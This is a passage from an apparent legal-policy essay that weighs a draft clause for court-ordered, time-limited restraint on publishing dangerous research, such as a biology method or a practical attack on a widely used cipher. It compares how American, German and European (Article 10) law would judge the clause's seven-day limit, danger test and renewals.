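The fifth line replaces a compulsory waiting period, which would be simpler but would impose a prior restraint on every author, though most papers threaten nobody. A German or Dutch legislature could probably make the notice compulsory, but an American one does better to reward authors who give it. Some authors will still publish without notice, and the government will then have to rely on the criminal law.

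American judges would scrutinize the seven days in the second line most closely. Justice Brennan would have rejected even a seven-day restraint, but *Freedman* allowed a restraint for the shortest fixed period that a sound decision requires. The government would have to support its request from the start with evidence about the particular method. The first line is close to Justice Stewart's test, and an American drafter could add "irreparable" to bring it closer.

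In Germany the clause no longer amounts to censorship, because authors don't need permission to publish and the state must go to court over an individual paper. It also names human life as the protected interest and requires the concrete danger that Teetzmann insists on. Under Article 10, it gives the order a basis in law and requires the judge to read the manuscript instead of a ministry's summary. "Substantial help" is still vague, but the legislature could define it by the test suggested for the biology paper, which compares people who have the method with people who don't.

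For a practical attack on a widely used cipher, a legislature would have to allow several months and more than one renewal, because thirty days is far too short to replace the cipher. Each renewal should require proof that users are still replacing the cipher and that nobody else has published the attack.
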